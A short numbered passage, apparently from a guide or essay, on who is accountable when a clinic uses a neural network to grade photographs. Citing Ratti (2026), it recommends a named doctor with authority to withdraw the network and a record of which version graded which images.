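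4. Who answers for it? Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, proposes that scientists control a method to the extent that it meets their field's standards and that somebody can explain its results in the field's own terms. The clinic can do a good deal about the first part by testing, but much less about the second. It can still put a named doctor in charge, with the authority to take the network out of use. She should keep a record of which version graded which photographs, so that the staff can call the right patients back if an error comes to light.
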